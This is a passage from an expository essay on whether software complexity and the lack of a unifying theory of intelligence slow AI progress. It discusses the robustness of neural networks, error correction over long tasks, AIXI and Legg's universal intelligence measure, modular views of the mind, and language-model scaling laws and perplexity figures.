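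Larger training runs need more engineering. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights in 2024, it used up to 16,384 chips at once. Over one 54-day period, 419 unexpected faults interrupted training, about one every three hours, and most were hardware faults. Meta's engineers had the system save its progress often and restart automatically, so it still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Yampolskiy quoted a summary that attributes the success of neural networks, after decades of disappointment, to factors including better software engineering, more data and more computing power.

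Software engineering can still delay AI, but the code behind a model mostly moves numbers around quickly, and it grows more with the size of the machines than with the number of things the model can do. It also has a clear specification, which is to do the same arithmetic faster. Brooks noted that tools and theory help under these conditions. However, products built around a model, such as a program that lets it send email or change a company's records, have to fit in with other people's systems, so they have the same kind of arbitrary complexity as Windows.

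None of these small systems is close to human-level AI, and nanochat's cheapest version can barely hold a conversation. The last steps to a full mind may still need a large amount of hand-written code, as Goertzel's view would suggest. But people who claim this now have to explain why, because size alone is no longer evidence for it.

### Breaking and bending

Windows is also brittle. "Software breaks before it bends," Lanier wrote, so it must be perfect "in a universe that prefers statistics". In a later essay, *The Gory Antigora* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he called software the only information structure in human experience so far that is brittle in this way.

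The programmer Eric Raymond disputed that in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006). He pointed out that changing one letter in certain fruit fly genes has a far from smooth effect on the fly's body. He was right about the fly, since such mutations can put legs where the antennae should be. DNA and digital media both rely on error-correcting codes that can fail. Biology also looks sturdier than it is because many embryos with serious genetic faults die before anyone notices them.

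But Lanier also proposed a remedy. According to Lewis (2018), he wanted the components of a program to recognise each other as patterns instead of following strict protocols. A system based on pattern recognition is designed to tolerate constant small errors. That is a fair description of a neural network, so the most successful AI has moved towards the kind of software Lanier wanted.

Neural networks can tolerate much heavier cuts than Windows could. In the digit experiment, compressing the genome further gradually lowered the recogniser's score, from 94 percent at a compression of 322 times to 79 percent at 1,038 times. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues removed eight ninths of the connections in a well-known image recogniser, retrained what was left, and lost no accuracy. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh deleted more than half the weights in language models with about 175 billion weights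 and adjusted the rest without retraining. The models still predicted text nearly as well as before.

There are exceptions. In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that a language model depends heavily on a few of its weights. When they set one of these to zero, out of seven billion weights in total, the model produced gibberish. Brains also depend on some parts more than others. A child may still learn to walk and talk after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the cerebrum to stop severe epilepsy, but a small stroke in the brainstem can kill.

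Small changes to an input can also make a neural network fail. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small for a person to see. The network had classified the original as a panda with moderate confidence, but it classified the altered version as a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. Such failures are unlike a Windows crash, and in some ways worse, because a crash at least shows the user that something is wrong.

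Wood argued that AI could tolerate faults, as brains do. Paul Beardow, a reader of Wood's 2010 post on buggy software, worried that a lost connection in an artificial brain might leave it running but make its output wrong. He asked whether people would trust such a machine or think it had something like a mental illness. The evidence supports Wood in that a damaged network usually keeps working, but it doesn't show that the network's answers are right, and long tasks require many right answers in a row.

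### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose that a job has 100 steps, that each goes right 99 percent of the time, and that any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Over 1,000 steps, the chance of getting every step right falls to about one in 23,000. LeCun used this kind of arithmetic in 2023 to argue that language models, which produce one token after another, must drift away from correct answers as the answers get longer. The system again looks brittle, even though its individual steps are quite good.

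The weak assumption is that mistakes are never corrected. People often make mistakes, but they notice and correct many of them. Suppose a check after each step catches nine mistakes in ten, and the system repeats any step that fails. The share of steps that end up wrong then falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. If the check catches 99 mistakes in 100, the share falls to about 0.01 percent.

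| Check after each step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Catches 90% of mistakes | 90% | 37% |
| Catches 99% of mistakes | 99% | 90% |

Better checking that cuts uncaught mistakes tenfold therefore allows a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. The checker can be less capable than the worker. For example, a compiler rejects many faulty programs without any information about what they are for. Better checking may partly explain why AI agents can now finish much longer tasks.

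Another method is to do each step three times and take the majority answer. If the three attempts fail independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises to 97 percent. But if all three attempts share half of their mistakes, the chance rises only to about 60 percent. Beardow raised this worry too, noting that aircraft carry several redundant systems in the hope that they don't all contain the same bug. In 1996 the main and backup guidance units on the first Ariane 5 rocket ran identical software, and both shut down over the same oversized number within a fraction of a second. Having different programmers write each version may not help enough. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program that separate people had written, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would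 have by chance. Copies of a single AI model have identical weights, so they are likely to share more mistakes than separate people do.

Checks also work much better for some jobs than for others. A programmer can run tests after each change, and a mathematician can have a computer verify each line of a proof, but someone planning a company's strategy may wait years to learn that the third step was wrong. Going back is also possible only if the step can be undone, as an edit to a file can if there is a saved copy, but a payment to a stranger or a dose of the wrong drug can't.

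## What would a unifying theory of intelligence have to look like?

Training can replace most of the hand-written code in a mind, but developers still have to try one design after another if they can't work out beforehand which will succeed. A unifying theory of intelligence would change that, and premise 2 would then stop being a reason to expect slow progress. The theories that helped the makers of microscopes and aeroplanes suggest four tests for one:

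- It should define intelligence without reference to humans. An IQ score only compares a person with other people, so it is no use for a machine that outscores everybody.
- It should predict how capable a design will be before anyone builds it.
- It should respect limits on computing power, so that designers can calculate with it.
- It should tell a builder what to change, and preferably how much the change will bring.

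No theory so far passes all four, though several pass one or two.

### Newell's single architecture

Allen Newell, who helped write some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, complained in 1973 that psychologists were playing twenty questions with nature. Each experiment settled one small point, such as whether people search their memory item by item or all at once, and nobody put the answers together. In his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he asked for one set of mechanisms that would account for all of cognition. He listed thirteen things such a theory had to explain, including how a mind uses language, learns from experience, acts in real time, runs on neurons and could have evolved. Herbert Simon, his long-time collaborator, preferred to model one task at a time and generalise from the models.

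Newell's own candidate was a program called Soar. It has many rules of the form "if the situation is like this, consider doing that", and it applies all the rules that fit the situation at once. If one of the resulting options is clearly best, Soar takes it. If there are no options, or several are equally good, Soar treats the deadlock as a new problem and works on it with the same rules. When it solves that problem, it stores the result as another rule, so it doesn't get stuck there again.

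Newell took limits on computing seriously. A neuron needs about a thousandth of a second to respond, and people make many decisions in under a second, so such a decision can take at most hundreds of steps in a row. He and his colleagues used measurements of people to estimate how long each kind of mental step lasts. In the early 1990s, a telephone company with operators in New York and New England was considering a new workstation that it expected to be faster. Wayne Gray and colleagues added up such times for the operators' every glance, thought and keystroke, and predicted that calls would take slightly longer on the new workstation. A trial with real customers confirmed this.

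Under premise 2, programmers can't make that kind of prediction, but this one was about a keyboard and a screen, with a human mind as the known part. The timings come from people, so they don't define intelligence in a way that would apply to a machine. The theory also did little to help builders make Soar more capable. When a version of Soar flew simulated fighter aircraft in an American military exercise in 1997, it depended on thousands of rules people had written about flying and fighting. Like Cyc, it gained new skills mostly when somebody wrote more rules.

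### Predicting with every program at once

Mathematicians instead started with an ideal learner not modeled on human psychology. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting how any series of symbols will continue. Suppose a computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by fair coin flips. A particular ten-bit program has probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and each additional bit halves the probability. Solomonoff's method keeps every program whose output begins with the data so far and predicts the next symbol by a vote in which each program is weighted by its probability.

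*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example that shows why the weights matter. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. If the shortest program for the even numbers took 20 bits and the shortest for the formula took 40, the program for the even numbers would get 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much weight. The method would then give 10 a probability close to 1. If the next number turned out to be 58, the method would discard every program that had predicted 10 and continue with the rest.

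*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains how strong the resulting guarantee is. A predictor loses one bit if it gave the symbol that came next a probability of one half, two bits if it gave it one quarter, and so on. If a weighted mixture of all the prediction methods a computer could carry out gives one of them a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture will never lose over 100 bits more than that method, however long the data go on. Someone using the mixture could therefore do nearly as well in the long run as the best method without knowing which one it was.

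Sterkenburg doubts that this result proves Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits, although people often take it as a proof. He doubts it because the guarantee holds for any weights, as long as every method gets some. The mathematics therefore supports keeping every method under consideration more than it supports favoring simple ones.

### AIXI and a score for intelligence

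Solomonoff's method only predicts, whereas an intelligent agent also has to act. In 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and called the resulting agent AIXI. AIXI receives observations and numerical rewards. At each step it considers every program that could have produced what it has experienced so far, giving shorter programs more weight. For each available action, it calculates the average future reward across these programs, assuming it chooses as well as possible from then on, and it takes the action with the highest average. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because an action that reveals something useful leads to higher rewards later.

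Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn this into a measure of the intelligence of any agent. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ).

The symbols mean the following:

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
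- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit.
- V(π,μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.

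Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5. Their weights would be 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.1 in the other, while agent B scores 0.5 and 1.0. Then

Υ(A) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23

Υ(B) = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1.0 ≈ 0.16.

A scores as more intelligent, although B has the higher unweighted average, 0.75 against 0.5. Nearly all of the score comes from very simple environments. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter regarded this as an advantage, because IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could only play chess and so deserved a very low score. But medicine and engineering also take many bits to describe, so skill at them would barely count either. The formula is a sensible measure only if agents that learn well in simple environments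 also tend to learn well in complicated ones, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the formula.

The definition doesn't mention humans, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person might score lower than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. However, Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language used to describe the environment, and a change of a few bits can reverse a ranking. If a language gave the two environments complexities of 5 and 2 instead of 2 and 5, A would score about 0.05 and B about 0.27. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to settle it.

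Some choices of weights prevent AIXI from ever learning to act well, as Alexander Meulemans and colleagues note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). For example, the weights might make AIXI nearly certain that doing nothing earns a small reward and that doing anything else ends all reward forever. It would then do nothing, so it would never find out that it was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights.

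Even supporters of the measure describe particular levels of ability by comparison with humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses Υ to argue that intelligence is a continuous scale. Its working description of superintelligence, though, is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and nobody knows what value of Υ such a system would have.

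The theory can predict the abilities of very simple agents. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that rewards an agent whenever it does something different from what it did last time. An agent that doesn't remember its last action can't discover this, so it's clear without running any agents that adding memory will help. In another environment, which resembles a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns much more. An agent that considers only its next reward will usually stay at the bottom, while one that looks two moves ahead will climb. But Legg and Hutter admit that such comparisons are usually difficult for more complex agents.

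*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents a prototype test that runs agents on a sample of environments. The test is useful for comparing existing agents, but it can't be used to predict how a new design will perform.

### Why nobody can run AIXI

AIXI completely fails the test about computing power. One reason is that we would have to know which of infinitely many programs will eventually produce a series of symbols to calculate that series' exact weight. Some of those programs run for ever without producing it, and Turing's 1936 result means that no general method can identify them. A computer can only run more and more programs for longer and longer. Its estimate of the total weight rises towards the right value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

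Choosing actions is harder still. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no procedure is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices, even if it runs forever. One reason is that two actions may be equally good, and a computer that keeps refining its estimates of both can't distinguish a tie from a difference too small to have shown up yet. Leike and Hutter avoided this problem by slightly changing the definition of future value and letting the agent accept any action within a small margin of the best. A computer can approximate this agent's choices and will eventually get them right, but there is no general way to tell when it has done so.

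Even if AIXI were given all the weights, planning would take too long. With only two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, the next fifty steps could go 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, different ways. AIXI would have to consider all of them for every program.

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built one simplified version, which replaced the set of all programs with a limited family of patterns and sampled possible futures instead of listing them. Their agent learned noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker and a reduced Pac-Man without being given the rules. This was an impressive range for one program at the time, but the games were tiny, and other methods soon performed better.

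A cleverer shortcut can't fully solve the problem either. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no method a computer can carry out will learn every pattern a computer can produce. Given any such method, a computer can run it and reverse its guesses, producing a series that always does what the method considers less likely. The method will never learn that series. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) likewise concluded in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that no usable algorithm can learn all computable data. Sterkenburg thinks we should conclude that no universal method of prediction exists, rather than that Solomonoff came close to one.

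### Legg's limit on short learners

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short, elegant program can learn even all reasonably simple patterns. A practical theory meant to cover only these patterns, rather than every pattern, therefore couldn't take the form of such a program either.

He counted a program as having learned a sequence of zeros and ones if it eventually stops making mistakes in predicting it. He measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. He proved that a predictor which can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*.

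The proof uses Putnam's trick and keeps track of program lengths. For any predictor, we can write a second program that repeatedly runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of its next guess. The predictor gets every symbol of the second program's output wrong. The second program is barely longer than the predictor, because it consists of a copy of the predictor and a few fixed instructions. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore always fails on some sequence whose complexity is hardly more than 1,000 bits. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence it fails on must have a complexity above *n*, so the predictor can't be much shorter than *n* bits.

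Legg also showed that the limit is nearly exact. For a complexity of one million bits, there is a suitable predictor that needs only about forty bits more than that, plus a constant.

He also showed that any given system of axioms has a complexity limit, which he put on the order of 1,000 bits. For any level of complexity above that limit, some programs learn all sequences up to that level, but nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular program does. He inferred that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment. This sounds like premise 2 in its strongest form, because it means that a complete theory is impossible and not just missing.

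The theorem, though, applies to predictors that must learn every sequence below the complexity limit, including sequences designed to defeat them. A simple predictor can still learn some sequences far more complex than itself. Legg's paper gives the example of a very short program that always predicts zero, which learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning.

Legg described one fixed, short program that learns every sequence a computer can produce at any reasonable speed. After seeing *n* symbols, it runs every program up to *n* bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next symbol using the first one whose output matches the sequence so far. It learns any sequence whose first *n* symbols take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce once *n* is large. The sequences that only long predictors can learn therefore take extremely long to compute, and probably nothing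 in the real world produces them. The short program is useless in practice, since after 100 symbols it may need about 2²⁰², or 6 × 10⁶⁰, steps for one guess. The obstacle to an elegant universal learner is therefore computing time, not program length. Legg concluded that a better theory would have to limit the learner's resources and consider how quickly it learns, which he expected to be much harder to analyse.

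The theorem is compatible with a powerful AI being simple to write, though some readers treat it as evidence to the contrary. It would apply to the short code of a system like Karpathy's nanochat if the code had to learn everything from the sequence it was predicting. But training adds a great deal of information from text written by other people, so the finished model counts as a much longer program, and the theorem's limit on what it might learn is correspondingly higher.

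### Recent proposals and a narrower theory

AIXI also has trouble with a world that contains other intelligent agents. It considers only environments that a computer can simulate, but no computer can run AIXI. So it can't consider the possibility that it is part of the world, or that another agent reasons as it does. To fix this, Meulemans and colleagues proposed in 2025 ideal agents that predict their own future actions along with everything else, and so have to learn about themselves as part of their surroundings. Two such agents can form consistent predictions of each other, and an agent that expects similar agents to choose as it does may cooperate where AIXI would not. This fills a real gap in the definition, since much of human intelligence deals with other people. But these agents are still idealised and don't bring the theory much closer to anything a laboratory can run.

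Genewein and colleagues tried to connect AIXI with current practice. They point out that a language model trained to predict huge amounts of varied text is in effect learning to compress it, because the better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store. Such training might therefore be a rough, practical version of Solomonoff's method. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues found that a model trained mainly on text could compress pieces of photographs to about 43 percent of their original size, not counting the model itself, which is far larger than the photographs. The PNG format compressed them to about 58 percent. If the comparison with Solomonoff is right, developers should add planning to a good general predictor, much as Hutter did.

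A builder can use this advice, but it doesn't specify how large the model should be, what text to use or how to make it plan. Developers had also already been doing these things for other reasons. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI theory is not what mainly drives modern AI, and that their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. They suggest that the theory may resemble thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for an engine either. But thermodynamics is more useful to engineers than this comparison implies. With Carnot's formula, an engineer can measure two temperatures and work out how far an engine is from the best possible one, whereas nobody can calculate what share of AIXI's score a given machine achieves.

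Physics does set a measurable limit of this kind on the energy that computing needs, though it applies to spreadsheets as much as to intelligent systems. At room temperature, erasing one bit must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. An Nvidia H100 chip uses around 700 watts to do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation uses more than 200 million times that minimum. Even if one operation erases thousands of bits, there is plenty of room for improvement.

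The theory that does best on the practical tests is also the most modest. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a way to study what a computer can learn from examples in a reasonable amount of time. Suppose that a program has to pick one rule out of *N* candidates, that one of them is correct, and that it chooses any rule that fits all its examples. The rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

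(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 2¹⁰⁰ candidate rules, a permitted error of 5 percent and 99 percent confidence, this comes to (69.3 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 1,480 examples. A builder can calculate this before writing any code, and can also see what to change. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of examples, while doubling the number of candidate rules adds only about 14.

Valiant's theory, like Abbe's theory of the microscope, is useful but narrow. It doesn't define intelligence or deal with an agent that chooses its own actions. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, and its formula usually gives far too pessimistic estimates for large neural networks.

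### Is there a simple core?

All of this assumes that intelligence can have a compact theory. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, thought it couldn't. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large collection of small processes, each too simple to be intelligent. He summed up his view of what makes people intelligent as "The trick is that there is no trick." A child building a tower from blocks, for example, uses one process to find a block, another to pick it up and another to put it down. Picking it up in turn requires processes for grasping and moving. Other processes, such as those for knocking the tower over or going to sleep, may compete with these for control.

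Robin Hanson made a more economic argument in 2014, in essays including "Irreducible Detail". He thought human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules, none completely general, and use many of them for each task. These modules would not work in every possible universe but often work in ours. If that is right, Υ measures the wrong thing, because it averages over all the universes a computer can simulate. Hanson also expected AI to advance through many separate improvements rather than one great insight. This has some support. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, and most of the savings came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

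Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom people now usually associate with sudden leaps in AI, gave an early warning of the same kind. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain all of intelligence, as a single equation can explain many physical phenomena. He described intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of specialised processes that depend on each other, organised in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He still thought a theory was possible. When he announced the paper on the Foresight Institute's website, he wrote that everyone had been "waiting for science to cough up a general theory of intelligence" and presented the paper as an attempt at one. But such a theory would look more like an account of how the body's organs work together than like an equation.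 His version gave builders a list of things to include but no way to calculate how well the result would perform.

Evidence from the brain counts against the strongest form of the modular view. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner and colleagues reported redirecting nerves from ferrets' eyes into a part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets responded to light as something they saw, although their vision was less sharp than usual. This suggests that at least some specialised parts of the brain get their abilities by applying a more general way of learning to whatever signals they receive. The experiment doesn't show that all of them do, and some abilities are clearly not learned from scratch, since a newborn foal can stand within an hour.

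*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay posted to LessWrong in 2023, argues that intelligence has a single core. It first compares intelligence to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program. A system either has this ability or lacks it, and very simple systems can have it. In 2004, for instance, Matthew Cook published a proof that a row of cells that switch on and off can run any program, even though each cell follows a table of only eight entries, based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The essay's second comparison is with probability theory, where a few reasonable requirements on how to weigh evidence leave only one set of rules. The essay infers that an important ability can be all or nothing, and that mathematics may allow only one way of having it.

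The author argues that people can think about any mathematical object with pen and paper, and that they cope with complicated things by treating them as simpler wholes, such as a market instead of a million traders. Any agent in a world much bigger than its own memory would have to simplify in the same way. The author concludes that general intelligence is one ability that every generally capable agent shares, and that a machine that acquires it will soon become far more capable.

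Both comparisons leave out computing time. Cook's cells can run any program, but too slowly for practical use, and they are not intelligent. Universality is therefore too easy to achieve to be what distinguishes people from pocket calculators. Exact reasoning with probabilities usually takes too much computation. A complete table of probabilities for only 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ entries. Real reasoners have to take shortcuts, and different shortcuts suit different problems, so the details that Hanson considered irreducible still matter.

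The essay also claims that language models only combine ideas they already have, that making them larger won't produce general intelligence, and that systems without general intelligence would be useless for intellectual progress. By 2026, AI systems built on language models had produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem about the advantages of quantum computers. At least part of the essay's account is therefore wrong. Either such systems have acquired the core, possibly through the trial-and-error training that developers have added since 2023, or research in mathematics doesn't require it.

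In 2018 Richard Ngo, who later worked at OpenAI, asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum exactly and calculate with it almost anywhere. Fitness is also a useful idea, but what makes an animal fit depends on where it lives and what else lives there. Natural selection is one of the simplest scientific theories, and it explains why giraffes exist, but nobody could have deduced from it that they would evolve.

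If intelligence is like fitness, people who believe in a simple core and people who believe in irreducible detail may both be right. A short theory could explain how a system learns, even if no theory predicts most of the details it learns. Such a theory would pass the first of the four tests more easily than the second, and developers would still have to run many experiments. But irreducible detail slows a project like Cyc far more than one in which a learning process finds the details by itself.

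## How much theory do the builders of today's AI have?

The people who build today's language models rely on partial theory and many experiments. They can forecast quite precisely how well a large model will predict text, but they found most of the model's design by trying things. Noam Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models. In 2020 he compared several versions of one of its components and found that some predicted text better than the usual one. He offered no explanation and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". One of those versions, SwiGLU, is now standard in openly released models.

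### A formula for error

Developers can't afford to try several sizes of a model when each attempt costs millions of dollars. Instead, they train many small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to choose the design of the large one. A team may risk a year of a computing cluster's time on such a formula, according to *Scaling Laws*, an online chapter about the method.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion weights, and fitted the best-known scaling law:

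L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and *L* is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training text, because nobody can predict a writer's every word.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate the loss. Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", then "like" 0.2 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are about 3.0, 1.6 and 2.3. Their average, 2.3, is the loss, also called log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^2.3, or 10, which means the model did as well as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

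Hoffmann's team used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. For these numbers the formula gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94,

a perplexity of about 7. DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, had four times as many weights but only 300 billion tokens, so its predicted loss was 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. The two models took roughly the same amount of computing to train. The formula therefore favoured the smaller one, and Chinchilla did turn out better. On a large multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 percent and Gopher 60 percent.

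In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had derived a different law. They concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should use about 5.5 times the weights but only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann's team recommended about 3.2 times as much of each. For two years, developers had built models too large for their training text. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, while Chinchilla was trained on twenty, the same ratio as Karpathy's $800 model.

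Hoffmann's formula needed correcting too. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, read the data points off one of the published charts and fitted them again:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The new fit barely changes Chinchilla's predicted loss, which rises from 1.94 to 1.97. But in the original fit, the limited amount of text adds twice as much to the loss as the limited number of weights, while in the new fit the two add about the same. Someone deciding whether to pay for more text or a bigger model would draw different conclusions from the two fits. The estimate of the lowest possible loss also rose, from 1.69 to 1.82, so it was less reliable than the predictions for actual models.

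### After Chinchilla

Chinchilla's ratio minimises the cost of training, but a company also pays every time a customer uses the model, so a smaller model trained on more data can be cheaper overall. In 2024 Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per weight.

Another complication is that many large models now divide their weights into blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights at a time, so a single parameter count *N* no longer describes its size. In 2025 Moonshot fitted a scaling law for this design. Using one expert in 48 instead of one in 8 cut the computing needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.69.

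None of these laws covers reinforcement learning, which now follows the initial training on text, or pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues published the first large study of how it scales in October 2025, after experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted the share of problems a model solves, *R*, with an S-shaped curve:

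R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

*C* is the computing spent on reinforcement learning, *R₀* is the score at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the amount of computing that gets a model halfway from *R₀* to *A*, and *B* controls the steepness of the curve. If a model starts at 20 percent, with a ceiling of 60 percent, *B* equal to 1 and *M* equal to 1,000 hours, it reaches 40 percent after 1,000 hours, 52 percent after 4,000 and about 58 percent after 16,000. More computing can't take it past 60 percent, though a better training method may raise the ceiling.

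The curve worked well when the researchers used the first 50,000 hours of a run to predict the result at 100,000. That is a modest extrapolation. By comparison, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. The reinforcement learning study also tested models on the same kind of problems they had trained on, so it provides little evidence of how well their skill carries over to other kinds.

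Reinforcement learning uses computing less efficiently than pretraining because a model may write thousands of tokens before it gets one piece of feedback on its answer. Developers turned to it anyway, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes as a shift away from pretraining, where there had been "markedly little progress" in scaling up. GPT-4.5 had used ten times more computing, and OpenAI soon retired it.

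Progress in pretraining then sped up again. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Some of this acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the sample was small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI had changed how it divides text into tokens. But that change came long before 2026, and Anthropic's figures also fell much faster that year.

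Most of the recent gains seem to have come from better methods rather than bigger training runs. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, reporting on Anthropic's figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), says the company's chief architect wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. A scaling law fitted to one training method can't predict the gains from a better one, just as Newcomb's law about the weight of flying machines held only for machines of the same design.

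### From error to skills

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures to argue that AI companies should agree on limits based partly on perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that AI's intelligence comes from training a network to predict or compress a huge amount of data. He called this "a much simpler and less interpretable process" than combining many techniques for particular abilities, which is how people built earlier software and how they may appear to build AI. In his view, those techniques mostly harness the intelligence that training produces. This view is nearly the opposite of premise 3.

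A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that companies limit how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not name a first limit.

The measure is worth taking seriously. Among 31 public language models from before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, average scores on 12 benchmarks rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed text. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 by late 2026, and according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, each drop brought new skills, from fluent conversation to results on open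 problems in mathematics.

Jared Kaplan, who had led the work on the 2020 scaling law and later co-founded Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one for predicting skills is that it ignores reinforcement learning. This can be seen by comparing OpenAI's figures with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks:

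| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

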